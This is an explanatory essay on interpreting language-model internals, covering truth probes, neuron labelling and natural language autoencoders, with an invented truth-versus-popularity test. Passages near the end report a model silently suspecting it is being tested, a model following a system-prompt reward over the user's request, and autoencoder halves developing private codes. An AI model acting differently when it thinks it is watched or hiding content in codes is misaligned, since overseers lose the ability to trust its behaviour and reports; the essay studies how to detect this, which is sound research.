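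This rules out "black" as the content of that direction, but other descriptions remain possible. For example, the direction could represent "yours" or "yours and open to capture". A researcher could test between these two at the corners of the board, where discs can never be captured. But "mine" and "the same colour as the next disc" never differ in any game, and we may have to accept that nothing could decide between them. Yuan and Søgaard's finding of similar board features in seven language models doesn't help, because descriptions that always coincide in Othello coincide for all seven.

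### A test with 400 statements

Truth and popularity are easier to separate. Suppose researchers suspect that their truth probe detects what people widely believe. They collect 400 statements, 100 for each combination of the two properties. (All the numbers in this test are invented.)

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Bats can see |
| False | Bats are blind | Owls are blind |

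They train the probe only on the 200 statements for which truth and popularity agree, such as "Paris is in France" and "Owls are blind". The probe is 95% accurate on new statements of these two kinds. They then run it on the other 200 and count how many it labels "true".

| What the probe detects | "Bats can see" group, out of 100 | "Bats are blind" group, out of 100 | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
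| Truth | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Popularity | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| An equal mixture | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% |

With 100 statements in each group, chance should rarely move a count by more than 10, so the three predictions are easy to tell apart. The mixture behaves like the probes that Bürger and colleagues explained with two directions, because the effects of truth and popularity on its score cancel out.

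Suppose the probe labels 8 statements in the first group and 91 in the second as true. It is then clearly following popularity, but the researchers can't conclude that the network represents only popularity. The activations might carry both properties. If popularity makes the larger difference to them, a probe trained on statements where the two properties agree would rely mostly on popularity. The researchers can check by training a new probe for truth on all four groups. If it is accurate on held-out statements from each group, truth can be recovered from the activations too.

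The model might also have learned popular misconceptions as true. In that case, a state that means "true" would give "Bats are blind" a high score, just as a state that means "widely believed" would. The researchers could start by using only misconceptions that the model labels false when prompted. They could also put a short passage before each statement. For "Bats are blind", the passage would give good evidence that bats see well and add that most people still think they are blind. This should lower the statement's score if the state means "true", but not if it means "widely believed". Passages of the same length on unrelated topics would show whether extra text alone changes the score.

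"Widely believed by experts" is harder to distinguish from "true". Researchers usually find out what is true by asking experts or reading their work, so they can't label the statements that experts get wrong. They would have to construct cases where an expert is known to be wrong, for example by giving the model a company's accounts together with an accountant's mistaken summary of them.

### Changing more than the answer

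The test so far concerns what the state responds to, but an intervention can also show how the model uses it. The researchers take "Owls are blind", which is neither true nor widely believed, and raise its score along the probe's direction. If they ask whether the statement is true, the answer "true" would tell them little on its own, because the direction might simply make the model more likely to produce that word, so they ask other questions too.

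| Question after the change | If the state means "true" | If it means "widely believed" | If it only promotes the word "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true or false that owls are blind? | Moves towards "true" | May move towards "true" | Moves towards "true" |
| Would most people say that owls are blind? | Little change | Moves towards "yes" | No change |
| Would covering an owl's eyes make it harder for it to hunt? | Moves towards "no" | Little change | No change |

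The last question is the most informative, because its answer follows from the content of the statement and contains neither "true" nor "blind". The researchers would need many statements, and the expected new answer would have to be "yes" for half of the follow-up questions and "no" for the other half. Otherwise a general shift towards "no" would look like an inference. They would also need the controls for learned interventions, such as random directions and whole-state patching.

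A partial result, like the one from the Eiffel Tower edit, would also be informative. If raising the score for "Owls are blind" changed the model's answer about hunting but not its answer about whether owls in a children's story need light to read a road sign, the state might represent something narrower, or the model might compute the second answer in a different way.

### Labels from the strongest examples

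Most of a network's neurons and autoencoder features aren't trained to match a label, so people name them afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that activate each one most have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how a description based on one dataset can mislead. The researchers chose neurons in BERT's final layer and read the sentences from a large dataset that activated each one most strongly. The sentences suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the apparent meaning changed with another dataset. The researchers concluded that we should distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only in one region of the activation space or within one dataset.

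The label a unit receives can depend on the dataset used to examine it. Suppose a unit's activation rises with the number of numerals in a sentence. Its top examples might all be football results in a collection of news reports, and lists of ingredients in a collection of recipes. Someone who saw only the news would call it a football unit, and that label would predict its behaviour on more news quite well.

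In automated labelling, a language model labels a unit from the examples that activate it most, and the label is scored on how well it predicts the unit's activation on other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this score can't distinguish what a unit does from what merely correlates with it, as the OpenAI researchers who automated the procedure in 2023 had already acknowledged. Joshi and colleagues warn that descriptions can score well even on random structure, so one control is to label the units of an untrained network in the same way and check whether the scores are lower.

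### What "one main job" settles

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that individual neurons can mostly be labeled. Until recently, most researchers thought they couldn't be, because each neuron responded to several unrelated things. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

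He thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the labelling tool was wrong. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

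In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a related model in several ways. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This second test is much harder to pass with a description that fits only one dataset. The researchers add that some neurons do combine unrelated meanings.

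However, testing rival labels on random text does little to separate them. Suppose a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, and a researcher labels it "ships". The test set has 100 passages about the *Titanic* and 100 random passages, 2 of which mention other ships. The label "ships" correctly predicts the neuron's response to 198 of the 200 passages, and "the *Titanic*" to all 200. If the researcher replaces the random passages with 100 about other ships, "ships" is right for only 100 of the 200. A good test therefore needs near misses, which are inputs that fit one label but not the other.

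Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at its inputs, which involve software and scripture, might conclude that it had two unrelated functions, even though it promotes the same word in both cases.

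A theory of content has to explain why a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars doesn't mean "cat or car". Such neurons may be rarer than people thought, and if most neurons have one main function, we can stop worrying about the most arbitrary disjunctions. But a single function can still be described in many ways. For example, a neuron that detects favourable reviews and one that detects words of praise would both count as having one main function.

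The number of jobs we assign to a neuron also depends on how we count them. Cammarata notes that his percentages vary with how he treats weak activations and what he counts as "one thing". The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. We could say that it means "the *Titanic*", or that it means "voyages of that era" and the *Titanic* is the best example. Both descriptions give it one job, but only the first makes its response to other voyages of that era a slight error.

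Understanding single neurons may also leave us far from understanding a whole activation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A complete description of one of that largest model's states would have to combine the labels of all the neurons it needs.

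### Descriptions in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at once and needs no labels for single units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains why the second copy is needed. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but researchers can measure how accurately the reconstructor recovers the original activation from it.

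Training repeats four steps:

1. Record an activation from one layer while the model reads a text.
2. Insert it into the verbalizer where a word's embedding would normally go, and let the verbalizer write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces a list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between this list and the original activation, then reward the verbalizer for a small distance and adjust the reconstructor to reduce it.

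The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which has to imagine, for each snippet of text, what a language model would be thinking at that point. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer close to this style. These two measures make the descriptions fluent English, but the summaries could also introduce Claude's own assumptions about what models think.

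### How Anthropic checked the descriptions

In several cases, the descriptions led researchers to something they could confirm another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA repeatedly described the user as Russian well before the model replied. This prompted the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

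The researchers also used edited descriptions to steer the model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's state mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. Opus 4.6 then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time. Replacing the model's activation with the edited reconstruction did not have this effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on a smaller Claude model with an NLA trained at another layer.

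In a second experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain output.

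The most important application is finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested, and fell when they steered it away from them.

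Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The state may also represent the topic of testing, since the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

A model's belief that it is being tested rests partly on artificial wording, so the belief and the wording usually occur together. To find out which one an internal state represents, researchers could keep the wording of an exam question and add convincing evidence that a real student needs the answer. The state should weaken if it represents the belief and stay the same if it represents the wording.

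### Why reconstruction isn't enough

The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes many false claims about the text the model has just read. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, its claims are plausible 64% of the time when they concern the general theme, 28% when they name a person or other entity, and 24% when they give a detail. For example, it might correctly describe a text as Korean history and then name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings independently.

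Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were noisy. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so training to reconstruct activations evidently did little to remove them. These results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. People want the tool for its claims about what the model believes or intends, which are much harder to check.

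Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an internal state and describing what it does. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, so a reconstructor that only had to recover Texas could do equally well with either phrase. But only the second explains why a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would represent Texas. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This tests a claim about what the internal state does, because the claim predicts a particular new answer.

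A description can identify an activation very well and still describe it poorly. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that he took this mostly as a sign that the cycle of description and reconstruction works, rather than that the descriptions are good. Ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

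*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the usual way and began training another with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
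| Deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims are implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends most on the part of a description about the last token. The false claims may also have been related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

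Training for reconstruction removes some nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, training soon removed the sentence because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. But a false claim that varies with the activation is useful to the reconstructor, so it can survive training.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B relies on individual claims in its descriptions to reconstruct activations. Replacing a claim with a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The real figure is probably higher, since the test often missed a topic that the activation was known to encode. Reconstruction remained good when the descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when Dingeto hid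 the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs with ordinary training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes. In a hypothetical example, the verbalizer might write "coin" whenever the story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn that "coin" means a key. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

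Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes based on word order or odd phrasing. But a French translation of "coin" still refers to a coin, so a code like Dingeto's could survive these changes. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

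The results on false summaries and private codes show that researchers can't tell from a high FVE whether an NLA's descriptions are right. To find out, they need to test a description against its rivals, just as they would test the label of a probe. These results come from much smaller systems than Opus 4.6, whose NLA makes far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so they don't show that that NLA's descriptions of what the model is thinking are mostly wrong.

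### Evidence for a semantic account

A semantic account of a state specifies what the state means and when it would be wrong. The theories of content require different evidence, but together they suggest five kinds.

| Evidence | What researchers would need to find | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The state follows the named property when other properties that usually accompany it vary independently | Harding, through her control condition; function-based theories, which need the same separation in the training data |
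| Predicted errors | The account predicts on which inputs the state will be wrong, and correcting the state there improves the output | Harding; function-based theories |
| Transfer | The account holds for new kinds of input chosen in advance | Geiger, Harding and Icard; Herrmann and Levinstein, for beliefs |
| Effects on inference | Changing the state changes conclusions that follow from its content, as well as the direct answer | Holists; Herrmann and Levinstein, for beliefs |
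| Success against rivals | The label predicts these results better than specific alternatives do | Geiger, Harding and Icard, who prefer the algorithm that predicts best; anyone who claims one content over another |

Claiming that a state means "this is a test" or "this is true" requires the full list, while claiming that information is recoverable or that a monitor works requires less.

Predicted errors are especially valuable because anyone can revise a description after the fact to include the exceptions. A failed truth probe, for example, can be relabeled a probe for "true, or false but popular". A researcher who predicts in advance that the state will be wrong about bats, and that correcting it will change the model's answer about owls or blindfolds, risks being proved wrong.

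Researchers might still disagree about which description is right even with all five kinds of evidence. Suppose training rewarded a model only for true answers, but popular misconceptions were rare in its training data. In the 400-statement test, the probe labels as true 8 of the 100 true but unpopular statements and 91 of the 100 false but popular ones. The state is then wrong about 183 of those 200 statements if it means "true", but only 17 if it means "widely believed".

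Someone who gives most weight to prediction would choose "widely believed". Someone who gives most weight to function could still choose "true", since training kept the state because it helped the model find true answers, and a state can fail at its function in unusual conditions. If the score falls when the model reads good evidence against a popular belief, both have a reason to prefer "true". If it doesn't, they can agree about every measurement and still disagree about what the state represents.
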